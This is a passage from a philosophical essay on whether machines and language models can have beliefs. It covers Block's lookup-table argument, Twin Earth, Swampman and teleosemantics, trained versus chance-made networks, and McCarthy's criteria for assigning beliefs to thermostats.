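So a chat of six remarks and six replies, which takes a few minutes, already requires more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. This kind of growth, in which each extra step multiplies the work, is called combinatorial explosion. Restricting the human's choices only delays it. With just 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, the machine would need 10⁸¹ stored replies to cover the twenty-seventh remark.

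Suppose such a machine did exist. Someone types that she has finished the coffee, and four remarks later she asks what to get from the shop. The machine suggests coffee, but her earlier remark only selected a branch of the tree where a programmer had already written that answer. A person would have formed a belief from the remark and combined it with the later question to reach the answer.

Nothing in the machine does what Blanca's belief does, which is to affect what she says, infers and does across all sorts of circumstances. A defender could reply that the machine's place in the tree is its belief. That place does depend on everything the person has typed, and Lewis's map suggests that a belief need not be a separate item. But a map guides many journeys, and redrawing part of it changes every journey through that part. Each of the machine's replies is a separate entry. If a programmer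 deletes this one, the machine fails at this point in this conversation but still recommends coffee in another that differs only in the greeting.

The programmers did the reasoning behind the machine's replies. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible answers without thinking of them. The person answering over a radio has to hear the questions, as the Martian does, but the programmers never hear them, so the machine seems to be answering on its own. Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because all it does is look up its replies.

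Block's argument is about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, but he adds in a note that the machine has no mental states. His requirement on inner processes is modest, ruling out only processing as elementary as the machine's. He would call aliens intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us.

### How an interpretationist can answer

A pure interpretationist can accept that the puppet and the table are believers. Schwitzgebel points out that views like Dennett's already imply something just as strange. On such views, a solid piece of balsa wood finds plaid dungarees hideous if it would always act like a person who does. The position is consistent but hard to believe of the puppet, because it means that the puppet wants coffee even though neither the body nor the Martian contains anything that works like a desire for coffee.

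A better answer about the puppet is that once an interpreter knows about the Martian, the best way to predict the body's movements is to interpret the Martian. If the Martian gets bored, the body will collapse on the kitchen floor, which nothing in Blanca's supposed beliefs and desires would lead anyone to expect. The beliefs and desires should be attributed to the Martian rather than to Blanca because that explains more. This seems right, but the interpreter can give this answer only by finding out what causes the movements, and watching the body's ordinary behaviour would not be enough for that.

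Dennett can say that the table could never exist. He asks what it would take to turn a thermostat into a convincing believer. An engineer might give it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear for complaints, enough geography to expect cold weather in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition to its behaviour requires much more internal machinery. Brains are finite, compact and fast, so they must have some efficient way of dealing with combinatorial explosion. Any real system that passes Dennett's behavioural test will therefore have a rich inner organisation, even though having one is not part of the test.

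Block replies that the table only has to be logically possible, because a merely possible counterexample refutes a definition of intelligence. That is fair, and the argument works equally well against a definition of belief. It does much less to weaken Dennett's test as a practical guide, since nobody will encounter a machine with 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

Block reports that Dennett also suggested an amendment that defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that accepting this amendment means accepting his point, because it is a condition on inner processing. He also finds the amendment unclear. Some cut-down version of the table might pass if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough. But if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, because for all anyone knows human brains only postpone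 it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's failing lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One difference in behaviour is that the machine runs out of replies after an hour. But its programmers could lengthen the table, and, as Block says, no human could converse for five hundred years either.

Schwitzgebel can avoid the problem in another way, because he counts conscious experience as part of the surface. On his view, something with no experiences is at best a borderline believer, and the table presumably has none. He also introduces a thinner notion, "belief*", for systems that behave in the right way whether or not they are conscious. The table would seem to have many beliefs* until its hour ended.

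### Do thermometers have beliefs?

Critics also complain that interpretationism attributes beliefs to things that are far too simple. When a wall thermometer reads 20 degrees, for example, one could say that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to report the truth, and this would predict its readings perfectly. DeVita makes a similar complaint about robot vacuum cleaners and language models in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*

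Dennett himself raises an even simpler case. We could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett does not count the lectern as a believer, because this interpretation does not help us predict anything new. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. More generally, *AI Wellbeing* reports that Dennett requires attributions of beliefs and desires to explain a system better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. The thermometer fails this test because the expansion of the liquid in the tube explains every reading.

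This reply rules out beliefs for thermometers and lecterns, but it should also rule them out for thermostats, since an engineer can understand a thermostat completely without mentioning beliefs. Yet in *True Believers* Dennett keeps the thermostat as the most minimal case of a believer, with about half a dozen beliefs, much as the computer scientist John McCarthy did. He says there is no magic moment at which more complicated systems start to have real beliefs.

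The meaning of "better" also matters. If it means more convenient for the observer, then a thermostat has beliefs when a layman looks at it and loses them when an engineer does. People would also lose theirs when observed by a physicist who could calculate everything they do. Dennett rejects that result, so he needs a standard that doesn't depend on who is looking.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes what he calls the unity condition. Attributions of belief and desire are legitimate only if they bring together episodes that no single mechanical description covers. One of his examples is an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That sentence describes everything the animal does to feed, so there is no reason to attribute a desire for food. Another animal gets food in many different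 ways, in response to many different sights and smells. In each episode it could do something to get food, or was in a situation resembling one in which it could, and it did something suitable. The notion of getting food is then needed to describe what the episodes have in common. A thermostat is like the animal with the tentacles, since "it closes the switch when the temperature falls below 65 degrees" describes everything it does.

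Bennett's condition is the best answer to the charge about thermostats, and it doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. But it concerns only patterns of behaviour, so the puppet and the table easily meet it, because their behaviour is as varied as a person's. To exclude them, an interpretationist has to add a condition on how the behaviour is produced, and would then disagree with a functionalist about very little.

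### From behaviour to inner organisation

The puppet and lookup-table examples show that Jackson and Pettit's inference from behaviour to folk roles can fail. How likely it is to fail depends on how much behaviour there is to explain and how much space the system has to store such a table.

If a toy calculator adds only single digits, there are 100 possible sums, and a small chip could store all the answers. A perfect score would be no evidence that the toy calculates. An ordinary pocket calculator takes numbers of up to eight digits, so there are 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ possible sums, far too many to store in something that size. If it gets a few dozen randomly chosen sums right, it is almost certainly calculating.

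The same goes for conversation, provided the questions are varied. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might print a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block suspects that a small table combined with such tricks could do as well as most people in a conversation test, since people get bored and misread things too. A friendly chat is therefore weak evidence about what is inside the system. Long, unpredictable questioning that depends on what came earlier is much stronger evidence, because a system relying on a table and tricks will eventually have no suitable reply.

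Even then, the evidence shows only that the system has some compact way of producing its responses. Block imagines a computer that uses no giant table but calculates the movements of all the particles in your body and makes a robot move as you would. He is inclined to say that it computes particle paths and doesn't think, although he admits that he hasn't fully argued for this. A functionalist has reason to disagree. The simulation includes the particles of your brain, so it probably contains some pattern that lasts from when you see the jar to when you walk to the kitchen, and that combines with other patterns on the way. Behaviour alone would not settle the matter, and someone would have to examine how the computer's states affect one another.

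More questioning would never expose the puppet, because the Martian can be as clever as it needs to be. Our evidence that people aren't such puppets is that surgeons find brains in their skulls, not receivers, and that people carry on as usual in rooms that block radio signals. This background knowledge is why Jackson and Pettit can dismiss the Martian. With an unfamiliar machine, somebody has to check whether something else is controlling it. Block mentions an infamous "machine" of long ago in which a small man was hidden, listening to the questions and answering them.

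## How can it be settled that a system has beliefs but open which ones?

Suppose an engineer opens an unfamiliar machine, finds no radio receiver or person hidden inside, and traces how its internal states affect one another. She may find that these states play the roles folk psychology gives to beliefs and desires, and still have no idea what the machine believes.

This can sound contradictory, because it is easy to confuse two claims. Let K mean "the engineer knows that", and let B(p) mean "the machine believes that p":

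1. K ∃p B(p): she knows that there is something the machine believes.
2. ∃p K B(p): there is something that she knows the machine believes.

If it is settled that a system has a particular belief, it is also settled that the system has beliefs. But it can be settled that a system has beliefs while it remains open which ones. Similarly, someone who runs a raffle with 500 tickets knows that one of them will win but doesn't know which.

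### Three kinds of openness

The engineer may be unable to name the machine's beliefs for different reasons. Suppose Blanca owns three pictures of a woman's face. The first is a photograph in a sealed envelope. She doesn't know who is in it, but she would recognise the woman if she opened the envelope. The second is a photograph of one of two identical twins. Nothing in the print shows which twin it is, but there is an answer, because only one of them stood in front of the camera. The third is a drawing by an artist who had never heard of the twins and made up a face that happens to look just like theirs, so there is no answer to the question of which twin the artist drew.

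The content of a belief or desire can be open in the same three ways:

1. The content is unknown. The system's present organisation fixes it, but nobody has found out what it is.
2. Something outside the present organisation, such as the system's surroundings or history, fixes the content.
3. The content is unsettled. Nothing fixes it, and several incompatible attributions fit all the facts.

If the CoinRun player had a goal, that goal was unknown but already settled before Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, because the trained network would already have run past a coin placed elsewhere.

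### Does functional role fix content?

How much the engineer can conclude from the machine's organisation depends on how functional role is related to content. Jackson and Pettit distinguish three positions:

- Functional role fixes content, so two systems with the same functional organisation have the same beliefs and desires.
- Functional role guarantees that a state has some content, but the system's surroundings help to fix which.
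- Functional role alone guarantees no content at all. A system's states could fill every folk role and be about nothing.

On either of the first two positions, the engineer can conclude that the machine has beliefs. If role alone doesn't guarantee any content, she needs further evidence, for example about where the machine came from.

The view that role fixes content fits how people use attributions. We say what Blanca believes in order to explain what she does. If someone else would say, do and infer the same things in every situation, it is hard to see what a difference between their beliefs and hers would explain.

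But Papineau argues in the chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation* that, for a functionalist, a "that" clause need only be a convenient label for a causal role. Suppose a neuroscientist calls two of Blanca's states "state 12" and "state 30", and knows that together they cause her to go to the kitchen. "The belief that there is coffee in the kitchen" is a more helpful label than "state 12" because it reminds us how the state combines with others. Any other labels with the same structure would give the same predictions, though, so the predictions don't explain why state 12 is about coffee.

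The obvious explanation is that coffee typically causes state 12. This explanation depends on Blanca's surroundings, and two people with the same inner workings can have different surroundings.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. Its people speak English and use "water" for the clear liquid that falls as rain and fills their lakes. That liquid is a different substance from H₂O, with a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ, but at normal temperatures and pressures it is indistinguishable from water.

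In 1750, nobody on Earth or Twin Earth knew the chemistry of the liquid they called "water". An Earthman called Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have been exact duplicates, even in the words they thought. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless applied to H₂O, and Twin Oscar's to XYZ. When someone points at a glass and says "this is water", they mean that it is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people around them call "water". Scientists may take a long time to discover what makes something the same liquid. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth and called its lakes "water", he would have been wrong, and later chemists could have explained why.

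Putnam's argument concerns the meanings of words, and Davidson extends it to beliefs in *Knowing One's Own Mind*. People can usually express their thoughts correctly in words, so if the twins' words differ in meaning, their thoughts differ too. When each looks at a glass and says "there's water in that", Oscar believes that it contains water, and Twin Oscar believes that it contains XYZ, although he wouldn't call it that. Externalists generally conclude from such cases that facts about a person considered apart from their surroundings do not determine the contents of all their thoughts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*.

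Suppose a neuroscientist has a complete description of Oscar's brain but doesn't know which planet he lives on. She can tell that he believes the glass contains something drinkable, and she expects him to drink from it when he is thirsty. But she can't tell from his brain alone whether his belief is about H₂O or XYZ, so she has to find out what is in the lakes where he grew up.

Someone who thinks that role fixes content can reply that the twins do share a belief. Each believes that the glass contains the clear, drinkable liquid found in the local lakes, and this explains everything they both do. Jerry Fodor recommended that psychologists restrict themselves to inner states of this kind. Putnam later allowed some flexibility, writing in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982) that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", and that whether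 he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. The shared description is reasonable to use when predicting whether Oscar will drink, but it doesn't settle whether his belief is true, because that depends on which liquid he is thinking about.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Other people are part of a person's surroundings too. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, because he relies on people who can tell the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, uses a case about illness to argue that the contents of a person's beliefs also depend on how other people use words. It has three steps:

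1. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
2. Now imagine that the man has exactly the same physical history, up to the moment when he tells the doctor about his fear, but lives in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various other ailments, including the one in his thigh.
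3. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, and the man has had no other way to pick up the notion. He therefore doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true.

The man's reaction to the doctor supports Burge. If he had been using "arthritis" for a category of his own, he could have insisted that he was right. He accepts the correction because he meant whatever disease doctors mean.

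A critic can redescribe the belief so that it is the same in both communities. In each, the man believes that he has the disease called "arthritis" in his thigh, which is false in one community and true in the other. Davidson, who once thought that only calcium deposits caused arthritis, objects that if other people's usage controlled his thoughts in the way Burge describes, he would often be wrong about what he himself believed. McKinsey argues that the arthritis case poses no serious problem for individualism, the view that a person's mental states don't depend on the social environment. All these philosophers can agree that the man believes something about his thigh, even though they disagree about how to specify the belief and what fixes it.

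### Content from history

Historical theories of content can lead to a more radical conclusion, that a state could have the right role and no content. These theories start from a problem about error, which Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* with a state that dogs usually cause. In poor light, a horse may cause it too. If a state were about whatever causes it, this one would be about dogs or horses in poor light, and a person who took the horse for a dog would have made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a long list joined by "or". Desires have the same problem. Blanca's desire for ice cream may lead to both ice cream and a stomach ache, but she doesn't want the stomach ache.

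Teleological theories try to solve the problem by appealing to purposes. On the usual version, something has the purpose of producing a result if it exists because past selection favoured things that produced that result. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, explains how purposes give rise to content. One part of a system produces an internal state, and another part responds to it with some behaviour. The state's content is the condition under which that behaviour achieves the second part's purpose. For example, a frog's eye sends a signal that makes the frog shoot out its tongue in a certain direction. The tongue system's purpose is to catch insects, so the signal means that there is an insect in that direction. If the frog snaps at a passing pellet, the signal is false.

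Papineau's earlier chapter applies the idea to beliefs and desires. A desire's purpose is to produce a certain result, and that result is its content. A belief's content is the condition under which the actions it prompts will satisfy the person's desires. The selection can also take place within a single lifetime, as when a pigeon acquires a purpose by learning to press a bar because pressing it has brought food.

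Some beliefs seem to serve a purpose even when false. Evolution may have inclined soldiers to believe that they won't be hurt, because those who believe it fight without flinching. This seems to imply that the belief is about something other than not being hurt. Papineau replies that keeping soldiers steady is an extra purpose, and that the normal purpose of any belief is to help satisfy the person's own desires. A coward who wants above all to stay unhurt, and who joins the battle because he believes he won't be hurt, gets what he wants only if the belief is true.

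Even history may leave some content unsettled. Earlier frogs survived by catching dark specks that were both flies and food. Nothing in that history seems to make the signal mean "fly" rather than "food".

### Swampman

Davidson's best-known example tests whether history is needed at all. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices any difference.

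Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, since it has never met them, and can't mean anything by "house", since it never learned the word. He doubts that it has any thoughts. He adds in a note that something made artificially or by accident could think, but that Swampman would first need time to build up a history of interacting with the world. Ruth Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984, and denied that it would have any beliefs or hopes, because it had not evolved.

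In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan argues that only history can fix what a thought refers to. Swampman has an inner state just like Davidson's thought of his wife. His actual responses are not a reliable guide to whether this state is about her, since he may once mistake her sister Elise for her in the garden and never find out. Counting everything he could respond to doesn't help, because he would also respond to a lookalike from Australia if she moved to Berkeley. Nor does counting only his responses in normal conditions, because normal conditions for a person's concepts depend on how that person learned them, and Swampman has learned nothing. Millikan concludes that his present dispositions place no limits on what his states refer to.

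Papineau defends the historical view but sets out the case against it fairly. It seems odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in, or the attractions of the dry bank. Success semantics, which doesn't appeal to history, can explain why. It holds that a belief is true exactly when the actions it prompts would satisfy desires, and that a desire's object is the outcome that typically results from it and makes it go away. Swampman has a state that makes him climb onto the bank, and doing so gets him dry only if the bank is dry. That is a reason to say he believes the bank is dry, even if he came into existence a minute ago.

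In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau discusses an example from David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. Surgeons of the future use silicon implants to help patients who can no longer form certain beliefs. One night, stray molecules in the laboratory happen to form a perfect copy of an implant, and a surgeon uses it by mistake. If the copy worked perfectly, it would be absurd for the patient to complain that it had the wrong history. Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student, asked Papineau whether it is all right to kill and eat Swamppeople if they have no thoughts and make no plans.

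Papineau agrees that it would be wrong. He says we care about the roles that states fill, and that his theory concerns what fills those roles in the actual world. A thirsty traveller would be glad of a pool of XYZ, but this doesn't refute the claim that water is H₂O. He argues that an imaginary Swampman likewise doesn't refute the claim that beliefs are products of selection, but he accepts that many real Swamppeople would.

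Peter Schulte replied that the comparison with water fails. Water's molecular structure explains how it behaves, but a state's history doesn't explain what the state does now, since Swampman's states do the same things without the history. Papineau answered in 2022 that selection instead explains why the same features occur together in many animals' representational systems. These systems recognise the same thing from different angles, for example, and adjust their responses through learning. Such systems can evolve separately, as sophisticated eyes have dozens of times, but Papineau thinks similar pressures shaped them all. In his view, this shared history makes representation a single natural kind.

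This explains well why animals represent things as they do, but it gives much less reason to think that nothing could represent anything without such a history. Millikan's argument is most convincing about particular people and places. Swampman has met neither Davidson's wife nor a lookalike of hers, so nothing connects him with one rather than the other. The argument is less convincing about the wet swamp, which is touching his skin. The middle position therefore looks the most plausible, on which Swampman has some beliefs as soon as he starts to act on his surroundings but acquires others only as he gets to know people and things.

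### Two identical networks

An artificial Swampman would arise if a faulty storage device filled a file with random numbers that happened to match every weight of a trained language model. This will never happen. Even with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the chance would be 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁸¹⁶, and real models have billions of weights. But if it did, the trained network and the chance network would respond identically to every text. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that their organisation also fills the folk roles.

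If role fixes content, the two networks believe the same things. If role guarantees only that there is some content, and surroundings help determine which content it is, both have beliefs but may differ in what those beliefs are about. For example, the trained network's use of the name "Peano" traces back through its training text to people who used the name for the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think such a link is enough for a model's word to refer to him. They compare the model to a speaker, Lucy, who can refer to Peano although her only belief about him is false. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, on Saul Kripke's account of names, speakers borrow a name from others only if they intend to use it as the others do. On that account, the trained network would need such an intention as well as the training text. The chance network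 has no link to Peano, at least until somebody types his name into a conversation.

If role alone guarantees no content, the trained network may have beliefs while the chance network has none. This depends on whether training is the right kind of history. Landau and Keren point out that a theory based only on biological evolution will struggle to explain how language models could represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as a form of artificial selection, in which a pattern of weights gets its function from helping to reduce the network's errors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that causal links between internal states and the world are not enough for content. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière also require a selection history that gives the states the function of carrying information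 about the world.

The kind of training may also matter. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers a model that names Warsaw as the capital of Poland after the capital has moved. If developers trained the model only to predict text, "Warsaw" is still a success as long as it remains the most likely next word. If they also trained it on human ratings that favour true answers, "Warsaw" is a failure. So if two kinds of training happened to produce the same weights, a historical theorist could say the two networks were doing different things when they gave the same answer.

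The chance network might eventually acquire content. Landau and Keren explain that, according to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a new Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. A network whose weights never change doesn't learn in this way, however many conversations it has. It would presumably begin to acquire content if its owners started training it.

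Unlike the chance network, an ordinary copy of a trained model has the same weights as the original because somebody copied them. Every language model in use today was either trained or copied from one that was. Historical theorists who accept training as selection therefore have no reason to rule these models out as Swampmen.

### The objection from particular attributions

A more direct objection to the idea that we can know a system has beliefs without knowing which ones concerns the evidence. The evidence that a belief-desire theory is true of Blanca consists of successful predictions and explanations, and these used particular attributions. Nobody could have predicted that she would go to the kitchen just from knowing that she believed something and wanted something. So it may seem that we can't be more confident in the theory than in the attributions.

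Sometimes earlier cases are enough to settle that a system has beliefs. If a stranger keys a sum into a pocket calculator out of our sight, we know from earlier sums that it has stored some numbers, but not which ones. Similarly, we know that Blanca has beliefs because we have often known what some of them were, and we are just as sure of it when she is staring silently out of the window.

This doesn't help with a new machine if nobody has yet established any of its beliefs or desires. Suppose a household robot keeps Blanca supplied with coffee. When the jar is empty it goes to the shop, when the shop is shut it tries another, and when both are shut it borrows some from a neighbour. Three observers explain this differently:

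- The robot wants Blanca to have what she likes, and believes that she likes coffee.
- It wants her to stay awake, and believes that coffee will keep her awake.
- It wants to harm her, and believes that coffee is bad for her.

All three observers predict the robot's behaviour equally well. Suppose that, given everything they have seen, the first explanation has a probability of 50 per cent, the second 35 per cent and the third 10 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent is the probability that the robot has no beliefs or desires. The robot has beliefs and desires if any of the three explanations is true, so the probability that it has them is 95 per cent, even though no single explanation has a probability above 50 per cent. This answers the objection, because successful predictions support what rival attributions have in common, even if they don't favour one over another.

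The answer works only if the remaining possibility is unlikely. For the CoinRun player in its training levels, "it moves right and avoids obstacles" predicts the moves about as well as any goal does, so agreement among observers who attribute different goals would be weak evidence that it has a goal. The robot's behaviour is harder to describe so simply. The observers must also make their attributions before they see what the robot does. Otherwise they could always invent a belief and a desire to fit the behaviour, as Dennett did for the lectern.

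Blanca can find out more about which of the three attributions is right. If the robot wants to harm her, it will stop buying coffee once she convinces it that coffee is good for her. David Lewis's principles for assigning content also make some attributions less reasonable than others, but proofs of underdetermination show that a system's choices can leave much about its beliefs and desires undecided.

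No such test would help with Oscar. If an observer replaces "water" with "XYZ" in every attribution, the predictions of Oscar's movements stay the same, because they depend only on his having a state that the sight of the liquid produces and that leads him to drink when he is thirsty. The observer can be sure that Oscar has such a state whether the liquid in the lakes determines the rest of its content or nothing does.

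On Millikan's view, successful predictions can show at most that a system's states fill the folk roles, and separate evidence has to show that those states have the right history. Swampman's behaviour is exactly as predictable as Davidson's, but Millikan would still deny that Swampman has beliefs. Biologists have evidence of the right history for people, and developers' records may provide it for a trained network.

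## How can belief be defined for a machine without listing its beliefs?

Observers need a standard for choosing between rival accounts of what a machine believes. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, proposed using such a standard to define belief itself.

### Two kinds of definition

An engineer who knows how a particular machine works can define belief for that machine alone. For the robot with two lists, she might say that it believes a sentence whenever the sentence is in list A. McCarthy writes such a definition as B(s,p), which means that the machine believes the sentence p when in state s. B is a complete assignment of beliefs, since it gives a yes or no for every state and sentence. McCarthy calls this a first-order definition.

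The engineer's definition is useless for a robot that has an internal map but no list A. A general first-order definition would need one formula, B(W,M,s,p), that works for every machine M in every world W. McCarthy thinks this is impossible, although he doesn't prove it. The likely reason is that very different mechanisms can fill the same role.

He therefore proposes a second-order definition, β(W,M,B), which says that B is a good assignment of beliefs for machine M in world W. It is second-order because it applies to assignments, which in turn relate states to sentences. "Good" means that B gives the machine the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true. β resembles the part of Lewis's Ramsey sentence that follows "there are states X and Y such that".

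McCarthy doesn't want to define belief by behaviour alone, because one mental state can stop another from showing in behaviour. For example, you may think someone is thick-headed but be too polite to say so. If somebody cuts the wires between a thermostat and its furnace, the thermostat can no longer turn on the heat. McCarthy would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because describing it this way may help the person who has to repair it.

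### What makes an assignment good?

McCarthy's main criteria for a good assignment are these:

1. It includes the obvious consequences of the beliefs it attributes. If the household robot believes that the jar is empty and that an empty jar means a trip to the shop, it should also believe that it has to go to the shop. It need not believe every remote consequence.
2. Beliefs change in a reasonable way. New ones should follow from old ones, or come from observations or messages, and they should not change too quickly. It would be a poor assignment that had the robot changing its mind about the jar every second in a dark cupboard.
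3. The beliefs are as consistent as possible. McCarthy accepts that we will sometimes have to attribute inconsistent beliefs to machines, as we do to people.
4. The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy treats goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if...". The more behaviour an assignment explains in this way, the better.
5. The machine believes what it asserts, unless the assignment also gives it a goal that involves lying.
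6. The assignment is economical. If B1 attributes only some of the beliefs that B2 does, and explains all the same outputs and changes of state, B1 is better. A stone that never changes or does anything therefore gets no beliefs.

He adds that some machines will also need beliefs about themselves, such as the belief that they don't know how to fly to Boston.

McCarthy's demands are milder than Dennett's. Dennett starts by assuming that a system believes everything its beliefs imply and nothing contradictory, then makes allowances where necessary. McCarthy asks only that a system believe the obvious consequences of its beliefs and be as consistent as the case permits.

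The criteria can conflict, and McCarthy doesn't say how to weigh them. If the robot announces that there is plenty of coffee and then goes out to buy some, an interpreter could decide that it was lying, acted irrationally, or expects guests. The first explanation attributes an extra goal to the robot, the second treats it as less rational, and the third attributes an extra belief. McCarthy expects further thought to make the criteria more precise, but wants them to stay rather vague because we use "belief" for a family of cases.

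### The intersection rule

The criteria apply to whole assignments. For single beliefs, McCarthy adds the rule that a machine believes p in state s if every reasonably good assignment B attributes p to it in that state, or ∀B (β(W,M,B) → B(s,p)). He describes this as taking the "intersection" of the good assignments. The rule also needs at least one good assignment to exist, because otherwise the formula would be vacuously true for every p and the machine would believe every sentence.

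Suppose the three observers' accounts of Blanca's robot are all reasonably good. All three observers say it believes that the jar is empty, so by the rule it does. They disagree about whether it believes that coffee is bad for her, so by the rule that doesn't count as one of its beliefs.

The rule also gives a precise way to say that a machine has beliefs even when it is not settled which ones. Every good assignment may give the machine at least one belief, even if no belief appears in all of them.

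### The thermostat

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat. Suppose someone has set it to 20 degrees. It turns the heat on when its thermometer falls to 19, turns it off when the thermometer reaches 21, and leaves the heat as it is in between. McCarthy considers two ways of assigning beliefs to such a device:

| Thermometer reading | First assignment | Second assignment | Signal to the furnace |
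|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 | The room is too cold. | The room is at 18.5 degrees. It should be at 20. | On |
| 20.3 | The room is OK. | The room is at 20.3 degrees. It should be at 20. | None |
| 21.4 | The room is too hot. | The room is at 21.4 degrees. It should be at 20. | Off |

The first assignment also includes the goal that the room should be OK.

At 18.5 degrees, both assignments give the thermostat beliefs, but they have no sentence in common. If both are good as they stand, the thermostat has beliefs at that moment, but there is no particular belief that it definitely has. However, the first criterion requires the second assignment to include the obvious consequences of its sentences. If the room is at 18.5 degrees and should be at 20, it is obviously too cold for a device with a margin of one degree. Once the second assignment includes this consequence, both contain "The room is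 too cold". By the intersection rule, the thermostat then believes that the room is too cold, but not necessarily that it is at 18.5 degrees.

McCarthy says it isn't clear which assignment is better. The first seems more economical, because the second now attributes everything the first does and more, but the second is useful to anyone who wants to allow for errors in the thermometer. Suppose the heat comes on when the room is really at 22 degrees. The thermometer may be wrongly reading 18.5, or it may be right and somebody may have turned the dial up to 24. The thermostat believes that the room is too cold in both cases on the first assignment, while the second distinguishes being wrong about the temperature from having a different view of what it should be, which a repairer would want to know.

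Neither assignment includes much else. McCarthy points out that the thermostat has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on.

He also denies that the thermostat needs to understand the concept "too cold". People can reuse parts of the English sentence "The room is too cold" in other sentences, such as "The soup is too cold" or "The room is too dark". The thermostat just has a state that turns on the heat, and no part of that state stands for the room or for coldness. We choose the language in which we describe its beliefs, and could equally well use French, so the structure of our sentence is not evidence of how the thermostat's state is structured.

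In his reading notes *Dennett's "The Intentional Stance"* (1990), McCarthy imagines a more complicated heating system, in which the thermostat shares one line with several thermometers and a furnace that can also refill its own water tank. Its messages now need one part to identify the device and another to specify what that device should do. This gives the signals a kind of grammar, although the thermostat's decisions are as simple as before.

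McCarthy admits that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he calls it a believer partly to provoke people. But he sees a modest benefit in doing so, because the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure and represent temperature in quite different ways. *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (McCarthy, 2006) compares such minimal beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1. We hardly need a number system to count one thing, but a system without 0 and 1 would be awkward. The comparison is a good reason for a general theory to cover very simple cases, but a weaker reason to say that thermostats really believe things, since a critic such as Bennett can treat them as cases in which the theory has nothing to explain.

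### Are beliefs like a cipher?

McCarthy acknowledges that a machine may have no good assignment of beliefs, or several. But he doubts that radically different assignments will be equally good for any system of practical interest, and he compares the problem to codebreaking to explain why.

In a substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. A codebreaker looks for a key, a list of replacements that turns the message back into sensible English. If the message is XQQK, it could be "soon", "tool" or "keep". With a longer message, she can't prove that her solution is the only one, but a second solution almost never turns up. McCarthy compares B to the particular cipher in use, and β to the general idea of a cipher. The machine's states and behaviour would then be the text to decode.

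Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, works out how long the message has to be. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Most strings of letters are not sensible English, so most wrong keys soon produce nonsense. Shapiro measures both quantities in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities:

- Picking out one key from 26! takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88.4 bits.
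- Each letter of the message supplies about 3.53 bits, which leaves roughly one in 11.5 of the wrong keys.
- 88.4 ÷ 3.53 ≈ 25, so after about 25 letters we should expect roughly one wrong key to remain.

With about 31 letters, a codebreaker can be 99.8 per cent confident that no wrong key gives a sensible message.

Even this is only probable, and a determined person can construct an exception. *Dual cryptograms* (McIlroy, 2003) presents a 129-letter cryptogram with two readable solutions, one about a fisherman who sues his captain after two mermaids get him drunk, and the other about a Las Vegas gambler in love with a birdwatcher.

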